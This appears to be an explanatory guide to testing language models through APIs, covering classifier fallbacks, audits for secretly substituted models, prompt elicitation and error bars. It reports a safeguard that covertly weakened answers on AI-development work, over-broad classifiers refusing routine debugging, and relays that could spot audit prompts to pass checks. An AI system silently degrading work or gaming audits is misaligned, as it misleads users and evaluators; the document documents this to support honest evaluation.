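Open-weight models, which anyone can download, come with weaker guarantees. Any company can host one under its usual name, so customers can't tell from the name which precision, instructions or software the host uses.

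### One name, two models

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It shared its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train competing models on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 was supposed to answer instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that users would be told.

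An average over all sessions is a poor guide to a test, because tests concentrate on particular subjects. In cybersecurity, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because the classifiers kept handing the work to Opus 4.8. Independent evaluators had similar trouble with science questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The testing company Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% (second place) when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% (94th place) when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

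The 37.6-point gap comes from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Opus supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score. Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows, because the higher one includes Opus's answers and the lower one counts blocked questions as wrong.

Leaving out the flagged questions is fairer, as long as the tester leaves them out for every model. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, compared models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without help. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. The comparison is clean, but it leaves out the subjects that the classifiers flag.

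The classifiers themselves then changed. On June 12 Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 because of US export controls, and on July 1 it restored the model under the same name with an additional classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports what happened when the company reran its benchmarks:

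| Mercor benchmark | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Software: integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Software: debugging from system data | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Professional-services tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The loss is concentrated where Anthropic said it would be, which is good evidence that the classifier caused it. Someone who saw only the two debugging scores could easily have concluded that Anthropic had weakened the model.

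Rerouting may not be the whole explanation. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on Mercor's software benchmark overall. If it did equally well on debugging tasks, the new classifier would have had to reroute about four fifths of them to cause a 19-point drop. Opus may be worse at debugging than at the other tasks, or switching models partway through may lower the score. The API provides enough information to count the answers from each model, which would help separate these possibilities.

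### How the API reports a switch

Anthropic's apps and its API handle flagged requests differently. In the apps, model switching is on by default for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and Anthropic labels each answer with the model that wrote it. But evaluators who ran Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had to search the logs to find out which model had answered, because the tool recorded each switch in a separate log entry.

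The API uses a substitute model only if the customer asks for one. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a flagged request normally returns a refusal. The response has the same status code as a successful answer, but its stop reason is "refusal", and it usually names a category such as "cyber" or "bio". If the classifier acts before the model writes anything, the content is empty, and the script has to distinguish this kind of blank, too, from a wrong answer.

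A weaker model answers only if the customer adds a "fallbacks" setting to the request or writes code that retries it. The API then names the model that produced the answer in the "model" field, marks the handover with a "fallback" block, and lists every attempt in the usage record.

Streaming, where the API sends the answer piece by piece, can still mislead a tester. If a classifier stops the model partway through, the fallback model continues from the partial text, so a single answer can come from two models. By then the opening message has already named the model the customer requested, and a script that reads only that message will attribute the whole answer to that model.

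After a switch, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the model that took over, for about an hour. These responses contain no "fallback" block. A tester who resends a saved conversation 50 times could therefore get one handover followed by 49 answers directly from the weaker model. The "model" field and the usage record would still show which model answered.

The safest way to measure one model is to leave fallbacks off and report refusals separately from wrong answers. Testers should also avoid asking these models to write out their private reasoning, for example in a "reasoning" field, because Anthropic has a refusal category for such requests too.

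All of this depends on the provider reporting what it does, and when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it did not report one kind of intervention to the users affected. The model's system card, the technical report published with it, described a safeguard for requests "targeting frontier LLM development". Willison (2026) notes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the safeguard would "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. The day after launch, following an outcry, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these interventions visible and have the API return a reason. Until that change, a researcher testing Fable 5 on such work could have received deliberately weakened answers with nothing in the response to show it.

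### Comparing two endpoints

When the response doesn't show which system answered, a tester can statistically compare answers from two endpoints, such as a relay and the developer's own API, or from the same API in March and in June. Let *P(y | x)* be the probability that the first source gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q(y | x)* the corresponding probability for the second. The tester wants to know whether *P = Q* for every prompt in the test. Because answers vary by chance, the tester collects many from each source and checks whether the two samples differ by more than chance would explain.

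Earlier checks, such as a 2023 study of ChatGPT's changing behaviour, mostly compared scores on benchmarks. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the text itself. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same character or token, and then estimated a distance between the endpoints:

*distance = average similarity among A's answers + average similarity among B's answers − 2 × average similarity between A's answers and B's*

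If A and B are the same system, A's answers resemble B's as much as they resemble other answers from A, so the distance is close to zero. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model about three times in four (median power 77.4%).

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models, comparing their answers with reference answers generated from the public weights. Eleven endpoints failed, even though the test accepted both full precision and the common 16-bit version. Answers from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from the reference answers about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. They were also less varied than they should have been, so the cause could have been a sampling setting rather than a different model. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed. The paper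 discloses this and says that no host saw the results before publication.

### One token an hour

Log probabilities make a much cheaper test possible. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate between identical requests, so the method averages them over a batch. For *n* tokens, the test statistic is:

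*S = (1/n) × Σ |average log probability of token i in batch 1 − its average in batch 2|*

Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.6 and −3.0 in the first batch and −0.7, −1.3 and −3.1 in the second. The differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so *S* is 0.2. A permutation test then shows whether that is unusual. The script pools all the responses, then many times over splits them at random into two new batches and recalculates *S*. The p-value is the share of random splits in which *S* is at least as large as in the real data.

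One request an hour costs $0.14 a year at the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues use. Hourly sampling would cost $146 a year with Gao's method and $332 with a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

To compare accuracy, they made 290 altered versions of five small open models. They scored each method by the probability that it rates an altered model as more different from the original than another sample from the original, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log probabilities scored 0.915, the algebra questions 0.878 and Gao's method 0.670. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probabilities over the algebra questions is price. Log probabilities were also much better at detecting very small changes, reliably revealing the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights. The algebra questions reliably revealed a removal only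 when it reached a sixteenth of the weights, and Gao's method only when it reached half.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months. They compared each window of 24 hourly responses with the next one, and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1 means that token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. Because they had no way to confirm which changes were real, they used this rule instead of the p-value to ignore small shifts and avoid false alarms on endpoints whose numbers fluctuate a lot.

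They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. OpenAI and xAI, which serve their own models, had one in a combined 9.7 years of tracking. The other eight providers, which mostly host open-weight models, had 36 in 33.1 years, about ten times the rate. A tester who wants an open model to stay the same may therefore do better to download it than to rely on a host.

Nobody outside these companies knows what most of the changes were. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. At least one change, to a model hosted by Chutes, was probably harmless. The tokens looked different but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

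The method also needs log probabilities, which only 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded (23%) returned. OpenAI's newest models mostly no longer return them. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter. That would raise the annual cost to only about $1.70, but a minimum of several thousand tokens would remove the method's cost advantage.

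### Asking a model to pick a number

Miao and colleagues' test needs only the text of the answers. When asked to pick a number, letter or colour at random from a list, a model picks some options more often than others, and the most common picks differ between models. The tester asks five such questions 50 times each, for 250 requests in all, and compares the counts with a stored reference from the developer's own API or from a trusted copy of the weights.

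Each question gets a chi-squared test, which checks whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance. The method then combines the five p-values, where *J* is the number of questions:

*T = (1/J) × Σ tan[π(0.5 − pⱼ)]*

*combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π*

The formula gives most weight to the smallest p-values. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, which is no evidence of a difference, *T* is about 64 and the combined p-value is about 0.005. One question that separates the models is therefore enough, which is useful because two models may share a favourite number but not a favourite colour.

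Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, substituting each one for each of the other 15, for 240 pairs. Most substitutions gave average p-values between 0.001 and 0.0001. The hardest to detect was Tencent's Hy3 served as GLM-5.3, with an average of about 0.005. For the four models they studied in more detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between $0.003 for DeepSeek Flash and $0.048 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Building the reference takes 5,000 requests and costs another $0.06 to $0.96, but the tester only has to do it once.

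The 99.5% figure is a poor measure of false alarms, because the endpoint was honest in only one of the 16 cases behind each average. The test uses a significance level of 0.05, so it should wrongly flag an honest endpoint about once in 20 audits. Someone who audited an honest relay every day would get about 18 false alarms a year. Repeating a failed audit before accusing anyone guards against this.

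### What a mismatch leaves open

These tests detect differences in behaviour, but none can show that a provider swapped the model, because a change of settings can also alter behaviour. Miao and colleagues demonstrated this by keeping the model the same and changing 26 aspects of its configuration, such as the system prompt, temperature or output limit. Even minor changes led the test to flag Claude in up to 31% of audits, and some made it flag the other models often. DeepSeek Flash failed 99% to 100% of audits after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase. A relay that adds a short system prompt to every request could therefore fail the audit while serving the model it advertises.

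For many testers this is still useful, because an added instruction can spoil an experiment as thoroughly as a substituted model. The distinction matters more when the tester wants to accuse a company of fraud. Miao and colleagues' method can also estimate which model best explains the answers, and in simulations it identified the substitute 98% of the time with only five answers per question. But it can only choose among models for which the tester has a reference, and it doesn't account for the right model running with different settings.

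Passing the test doesn't prove that the endpoint always serves the advertised model either. A relay can check incoming prompts for audit questions and send only those to the real model. Five published questions repeated 50 times each would be easy to spot. A tester can write new ones, but must then collect a new reference. A relay might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. Miao and colleagues estimated the proportion accurately in simulations that assumed the relay chose requests at random, but they have not tested the method on a live service. A relay that diverts only long, expensive requests would pass an audit made up of short ones.

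The test questions also differ from real work. Miao and colleagues turn reasoning off where possible and otherwise set it to the lowest level. A matching result therefore doesn't show that the relay passes on a request for high reasoning effort, and reasoning accounts for most of the cost of a hard question. The test by Chauvin and colleagues checks only the first token, so it could miss a change that makes the model stop earlier.

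### Evidence from resold access

Resellers have a financial reason to secretly substitute a cheaper model. In the price list that Miao and colleagues compiled in September 2026, GPT-6 Sol costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna. A reseller that charges for Sol but serves Luna keeps nearly all of the money, and a customer who asks easy questions may never notice.

How often this happens is harder to establish, because the 240 substitutions were staged and show only that a test can catch cheating. For evidence from real services, Miao and colleagues cite *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which found deceptive model claims "at a meaningful scale" among shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to other companies' models. The audit by Gao and colleagues gives a firmer number, 11 of 31 endpoints, but for a milder problem. Those were mostly established companies hosting a model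 they were free to alter, and most of them didn't say how they had altered it. Only two of the nine disclosed any change that could affect the answers. Together AI mentioned quantization, and Fireworks mentioned semantic caching, which reuses stored answers for similar prompts. Such caching could ruin a test that repeats a question to see how much the answers vary.

A surprising result from a relay is therefore weak evidence about the named model until someone reproduces it on the developer's own API. Rerunning only the surprising prompts is usually cheap and, unlike a set of questions about random numbers, tests the surprising behaviour directly.

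### What to record

A published test should give the date and time of the run, because Fable 5 scored differently in June and July. It should name the provider and, if the tester used a relay, the host behind it. It should also give both the model identifier the script requested and the one the API returned, since a difference may indicate a fallback.

The report should list the settings used, including the system prompt, reasoning effort, output limit, temperature (if the model accepts one), and whether fallbacks were on. For any setting the tester didn't change, it should give the default on the day of the test.

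Raw outputs are the most valuable part of the record. The script should save each complete response, including the stop reason, refusal category, fallback blocks and token counts, because the text alone won't show why an answer is blank. Inspect, a free testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), saves refusal details in a structured form. It is also worth asking the same endpoint a few multiple-choice questions 50 times each on the day of the test and publishing the answers, so that anyone who gets a different result next year can compare them with the endpoint's answers then. Five such questions would add about five cents to the bill for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and more for a more expensive model.

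## Prompts and settings: why a failure proves less than a success

Suppose a tester confirms from the log that the right model answered with the intended settings, but the answer was wrong. Gwern Branwen, a writer with early access to GPT-3, argued in 2020 that such a failure usually doesn't show that the model can't do the task: "The question is not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works."

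One genuine success, under any prompt, is enough to show that a model has a capability, whereas saying the model lacks it means saying that no possible prompt would work. How much we can learn from a failure therefore depends on how well the tester searched for a prompt and settings that work, a process called elicitation. Gwern compares this to IQ testing, where a child can easily fail on purpose, or because they dislike the psychologist, but can hardly get a top score by accident.

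OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to continue text, so the prompt had to show what kind of text to continue. In the paper introducing the model, OpenAI reported a below-chance score on a benchmark about whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Better prompts later raised the score above 70%. For translation from French, a prompt with ten worked examples did worse than one with none, apparently because the examples looked like a narrative to follow.

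The software around the model caused failures too. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of language models, used AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, to look for questions the model would get wrong. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them. It would probably have solved some on a second try anyway, since Marcus and Davis had picked questions it had failed once. But the game also hid part of the prompt and changed the settings, so failures in the game were poor evidence about GPT-3.

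Taken literally, Gwern's rule means that no test can show that a model lacks an ability, because someone can always propose another prompt. Some failures are still much more informative than others. Gwern tested GPT-3 on parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s) and looked at the probabilities it gave the two answers. They stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many worked examples he added. If the model had been learning the rule, the right answer should have become more probable. Testers mostly can't make this check on OpenAI's newest models because they don't have access to log probabilities.

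### When a success misleads

A correct answer may be a lucky guess. On a question with two possible answers, a model that guesses at random has a 97% chance of being right at least once in five attempts.

Memorised text is harder to rule out. When Gwern tried to get new versions of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", GPT-3 kept producing chunks of the original under every setting. Someone who didn't know the poem might have thought the model was good at writing nonsense verse. In arithmetic, larger numbers make memorisation less likely. There are about a million pairs of numbers below 1,000, so a large model could have stored many of the sums, but there are more than eight billion pairs of five-digit numbers. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* also wanted testers to study the model's wrong answers, which were obviously not random and might show what it was doing instead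 of adding.

If the questions are about a document, the tester can also ask them without providing it, to check whether the model can answer from what it already knows. Anthropic built a recall test for Claude from a text newer than the model's training data, but still had to watch for proposed questions that Claude could answer from general knowledge, such as what the Department of Transportation does.

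Whether choosing among several answers is fair depends on who or what chooses. OpenAI's early API had a "best of" option that generated several answers and returned the one the model rated most probable. A tester who reports using it is measuring the model plus a selection rule that makes no use of the correct answer. If the tester picks the right answer out of twenty by hand, the result partly reflects the tester's skill.

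Gwern replied in the same discussion that bad prompts and settings distort results more than cherry-picking does. He wrote that cherry-picking can make a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries look perfect, while a bad prompt can cut a reliable model's success rate to one in billions. His numbers are only illustrative, but a simple example supports him. Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to a wrong answer and 35% to the right one. At a temperature of zero, it will be wrong every time, and repeating the test fifty times will only make the tester more confident that the model fails.

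### The nonsense questions

In July 2020 Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 how many eyes the sun has, and it answered one. When he asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, it answered two. People soon cited *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (Lacker, 2020) as proof that the model was stupid.

Lacker used OpenAI's default prompt for questions and answers. It contained five factual questions, each with a confident answer, and no example of a refusal. He also asked his questions in sequence, so each absurd answer became part of the prompt for the next question. He warned that a different prompt could change the results drastically.

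Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded with a new prompt. It described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and gave two nonsense questions as examples. The prompt worked, but Cammarata hadn't tried many others and said the result might have been luck. So Arram Sabeti tested a longer version, with 13 examples and the temperature at zero, in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. The last row of this table is a count from Sabeti's transcript.

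| Kind of question | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nonsense | 14 of 15 |
| Common factual questions | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated questions | 8 of 10 |
| Sensible but physically impossible | 6 of 6 |
| Sensible but unknowable | 5 of 10 |
| Sensible rewrites of the prompt's nonsense examples | 2 of 8 |

Sabeti's total for sensible questions, 29 of 36, leaves out the last row. It also counts a question about how hard drives work as correct, although GPT-3 rejected it at first. Both of the prompt's examples that began with "How" were nonsense. Sabeti added two sensible "How" examples, and GPT-3 then answered the question. The rewrites in the last row suggest that the model was relying heavily on such surface features. It answered "yo be real" when Sabeti asked why Hawaii has so many rainbows, presumably because one of the nonsense examples also mentioned Hawaii and rainbows.

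In 2022 a LessWrong user called rictic revived the idea in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had used nonsense questions in The Economist to argue that GPT-3 was clueless. rictic found that GPT-3 could often spot such questions when told to expect some. Ernest Davis suspected that it was instead separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) added a third option, "I don't know", for meaningful questions that GPT-3 couldn't answer, and published every question he ran with that prompt.

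GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when Davis asked whether there are as many muses as planets, and again when he asked whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. Both questions are odd, but they make sense. It said it didn't know whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license. Davis's changes to the prompt could have caused the rejections, so he also ran some of the questions with rictic's exact wording. GPT-3 rejected the same ones. He concluded from a very small sample that GPT-3 did better than chance but wasn't reliable.

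Better settings helped only partly. When another reader posted similar rejections under rictic's post, Gwern reran the questions with a setting that returned the best of 20 answers. GPT-3 no longer rejected a question about the size of the philosopher Lysander Spooner's childhood home, and sensibly answered that there was no record. But it made up names for President Harding's great-grandparents. It also rejected a question about whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla, which it had answered correctly for the other reader.

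Another commenter objected that warning a model about nonsense questions makes them much easier to spot, and gave rough numbers. If the model, without a warning, assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a question is nonsense, and objects only when the probability reaches 80%, the evidence in the question must multiply the odds by about 40,000. If the warning raises the starting probability to one in three, the evidence must multiply the odds by only 8. A crude clue, such as two words that rarely appear together, might be enough.

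Lacker had therefore measured GPT-3's propensity to play along with nonsense under the default prompt, while Cammarata had measured its capability to spot nonsense when told to look. GPT-3 had some of this capability, but the Davis and Sabeti results show that it was weaker than the first successes suggested. A repaired prompt needs its own controls, because a model that replied "yo be real" to everything would have scored 15 out of 15 on Sabeti's nonsense questions. The useful controls were strange but sensible questions, and sensible questions that resembled the examples.

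The failure itself didn't last. Later in 2022, a commenter reported that the new ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's questions without any special prompt.

### A sentence hidden in a long document

In November 2023 Greg Kamradt tested whether models could use the very long inputs that companies had started to advertise. He filled the input with essays by the investor Paul Graham, inserted an unrelated sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco (eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day), and asked the model about it. According to his slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, he tried 15 document lengths and 15 positions for the sentence with GPT-4 Turbo, and 35 of each with Claude 2.1. GPT-4 scored the answers.

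GPT-4 Turbo's recall fell above 73,000 tokens when the sentence was 7% to 50% of the way through the input, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well*. Claude 2.1 did worse. It nearly always found the sentence at the very beginning or end, but its accuracy dropped sharply above about 90,000 tokens. The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo* called retrieval from longer inputs "basically useless" wherever reliability matters.

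This test was expensive for one person. The Claude grid had 35 × 35 = 1,225 documents averaging about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 123 million tokens in all. At $8 per million input tokens, the price given in Curiosity's *Claude 2.1*, that comes to about $980. Trying a different prompt first on ten documents of 150,000 tokens each would have cost $12.

Anthropic started Claude 2.1's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" and let the model continue. This raised the score on Anthropic's evaluation from 27% to 98%, as Willison (2023) noted in *6th December 2023*. Anthropic explained that it had trained Claude 2.1 to avoid answering when a document gave too little support, as with a stray sentence about sandwiches among essays on startups. AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"* adds that Claude didn't have the same trouble with sentences that belonged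 in the document.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this explanation, but other evidence fits it. The question was about the most "fun" thing to do in San Francisco, while the hidden sentence gave the "best" thing. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Claude Rated for Incorrect Answers and False Claims* considers this mismatch a good reason not to answer. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) tested nine models with three different hidden sentences. GPT-4 Turbo did worse with the San Francisco sentence, which conflicted with its training data, than with the other two.

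Claude 2.1's 98% score with the new prompt shows that it could find the sentence, so the original failure was not a limit on retrieval. But the new prompt made the task easier, because it instructed the model to quote a sentence and kept it from starting with a refusal. A control would use documents without the hidden sentence, to test whether Claude reports that the answer is missing or quotes something irrelevant. The 27% score with the original prompt remains useful to anyone who asks plain questions about contracts and needs to know about the one clause that doesn't belong.

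GPT-4 Turbo's result may also have depended on the test's software. In the OpenAI forum thread *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a user reran the test by calling the API directly instead of through LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. Another thread, *Processing Large Documents*, quotes the result as 100% retrieval, even with a single copy of the sentence. The user who reran the test suspected that the direct calls made the difference, but OpenAI could also have changed the model between the two tests.

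Leading models now find a single hidden sentence almost every time, so the original test no longer separates them. The test was easy partly because the question and the hidden sentence shared words. Chroma, a company that sells a search database for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. The models were nearly perfect on the original test but became less reliable on other tasks as the input grew. Chroma benefits commercially if long inputs work badly, but users can easily check its point about shared words by rewording the question.

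### Wording, tools and second chances

Rewording a prompt seems to matter much less for current models than it did for GPT-3. In the vibe-testing experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, neutral rewrites barely changed GPT-5.1's win rate, while adding information about the user could reverse the result. The experiment used short coding tasks, but its results suggest that a tester should vary the information in a prompt before varying its wording.

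Layout can still make a difference. In its guide to long prompts, Anthropic recommends putting the documents first and the question last, and reports that this improved answers by up to 30% in tests. Reasoning effort matters too, though more isn't always better, as Willison found in his pelican tests. A comparison at one effort level, with one layout, may therefore favour whichever model they suit. *The Needle In a Haystack Test*, Arize's rerun of Kamradt's test, used different prompt templates for different models to try to show each at its best. This makes a comparison of capabilities fairer, as long as similar effort goes into getting the best from each model.

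Tools can change what a model has to do to pass a test. Lacker asked GPT-3 to reverse a list of eight numbers, and it got the order wrong. When he asked for a line of Ruby code to reverse a list, the code was correct. GPT-3 would have failed a test that required it to reverse the list itself, but passed one that ran its code.

Retry rules have a similar effect, as a chess test from spring 2025 shows. Karthik Tadepalli, a strong amateur player, played one game against each of the major models and recorded how long each lasted before it hallucinated, for example by making an illegal move. Excluding DeepSeek R1, which lost too quickly to count, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 completed a full game without hallucinating, and neither played particularly well. OpenAI's o4-mini played the best moves and had the better position when it hallucinated after 15 moves.

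The ranking therefore depends on the rule for illegal moves. If the first illegal move ends the game, the test mostly measures whether a model can keep track of the board. If the script reports the error and asks for another move, the test measures how well the model plays when the script checks the rules for it. A commenter remembered the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo playing very long games, and Tadepalli suspected that the program running those games had told the model when a move was illegal.

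Allowing one retry after an illegal move could greatly improve a model's results. A model that makes an illegal move 2% of the time has a 45% chance of getting through 40 moves (0.98⁴⁰). If it gets one retry per move and the errors are independent, both attempts are illegal only 0.04% of the time, and its chance of finishing rises to 98%. The real gain would be smaller, because a model that has misremembered where the bishop is will probably misremember it again.

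The models also kept track of the game in different ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out the full list of moves each time. o3 tried and failed to use a Python chess library, so it had to reconstruct the board with every move. Tadepalli thought o3 might have played better with a working library. In earlier casual games, o3 had played catastrophically after Tadepalli asked for "blindfolded" chess, an instruction that may have discouraged it from writing the position down. A tester could easily have mistaken the effects of any of these differences for a difference in chess skill.

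### Testing a failure before publishing it

Before claiming that a model can't do something, a tester should try a few questions with four or five prompts that differ in substance, such as a bare request, one that explains the purpose and the form of the answer, one with worked examples, and one that lets the model write and run code. Reading the failed answers often suggests what to change next. Sabeti found the problem with "How" by rereading the examples, and Claude 2.1's answers citing insufficient context pointed to the cause of its low score.

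The test should also include a task the tester knows the model can do, in the same format and at the same length. If the model fails that too, the script or the settings are probably at fault. In a long-document test, the tester could hide two sentences, one that fits its surroundings and one that doesn't. Claude 2.1 would have done much better at finding the first, which would have shown that length wasn't the whole problem.

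The tester should report both the best and the typical result across prompts. The best result is evidence of what the model can do, and the typical one is a better guide to what a user will get without searching for a good prompt. Choosing the prompt with the highest score inflates the result. Suppose five prompts are equally good and each gets half of all questions right in the long run. With 20 questions, chance typically moves each score by about 11 percentage points, and if the scores vary independently, the best of the five will average about 63%. The tester can avoid this inflation by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

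If the best prompt still fails, the claim should state the prompts tried, the effort level, the tools and the retry rule. "Claude 2.1 found an out-of-place sentence 27% of the time when asked a plain question" was still true after Anthropic published its fix, but the fix would have disproved "Claude 2.1 can't find facts in long documents" after about two weeks.

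## How many runs a claim needs

A figure like Claude 2.1's 27% is an estimate. If a tester sends the same prompts again, the number of right answers will probably change, even if the model hasn't. How much it changes depends on the number of runs and the number of different prompts they cover.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks each token at random. The temperature *T* changes the probabilities it uses. If token *i* has probability *pᵢ* at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature *T* is:

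*pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)*

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, the first token's probability rises to 69%, and at 0.1 it rises to 98%. At zero, the software always picks the more likely token.

Models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which should make every answer the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the rounded result. If a computer keeps three digits, 1,230 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,230 when it adds one 4 at a time, because it rounds 1,234 down each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds up to 1,240.

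The order changes because a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the customer can't control. Thinking Machines ran the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got identical results, which is evidence against an earlier common explanation, that the order changes because a chip's parallel processors finish unpredictably.

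The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, then Feynman's birthplace was "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in eight. With software that always adds in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

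LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of this variation, and introduces a deterministic mode for SGLang, a free program for serving models. This helps people who run open models themselves, but API customers usually can't change the server, and their requests may also go to different chips. Chauvin and colleagues therefore had to average log probabilities over many requests.

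Testers mostly can't set the temperature on the newest models, and OpenRouter ignores the setting for Claude Opus 4.7. Reasoning adds more variation between runs. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that the model determines when and how much to think, so two identical requests can get different amounts of reasoning.

Losing the option to set the temperature to zero is a smaller problem for testers than it might seem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose that at the normal temperature, a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. At temperature zero, it always gets a question right if that chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong otherwise. If each question runs once, the score's variance per question is 1/4 at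 either temperature. Repeating the questions can reduce this towards 1/12 at the normal temperature, but doesn't reduce it at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature to zero can also shift the score. If the chances are spread evenly from a third to 100%, the average rises from 67% to 75%.

### How precise a success rate is

If a model succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, the observed rate is 80%, but the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. The true rate is the share of successes in an endless series of runs. This range is a 95% Wilson interval:

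*centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)*

*half-width = z × √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²] / (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96. For 8 successes in 10, the centre is 0.717 and the half-width is 0.227.

| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], gives 55% to 105% for 8 of 10. For 10 of 10, it gives 100% to 100%, which would mean that ten runs had proved the model never fails. The Wilson interval for 10 of 10 is 72% to 100%.

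Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked both formulas on simulated tests where they knew the true rate. The familiar formula assumes averages follow a bell curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) guarantees only for large samples. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often in smaller tests. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones stayed close to 95% even in very small tests. SciPy, a free Python library, calculates the Wilson interval in a line or two of code.

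A result of no failures needs its own calculation. If a model fails at rate *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is:

*f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

A model that doesn't fail in 50 runs could still have a failure rate near 6%. A tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand behaviour at least once. With 1,000 runs, the chance of missing it is 37%. At the 8 cents a drawing that Castillo paid in the pelican test, 3,000 runs would cost $240.

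### Comparing two models

It takes many more runs to show that one model is better than another. The number needed per model is:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

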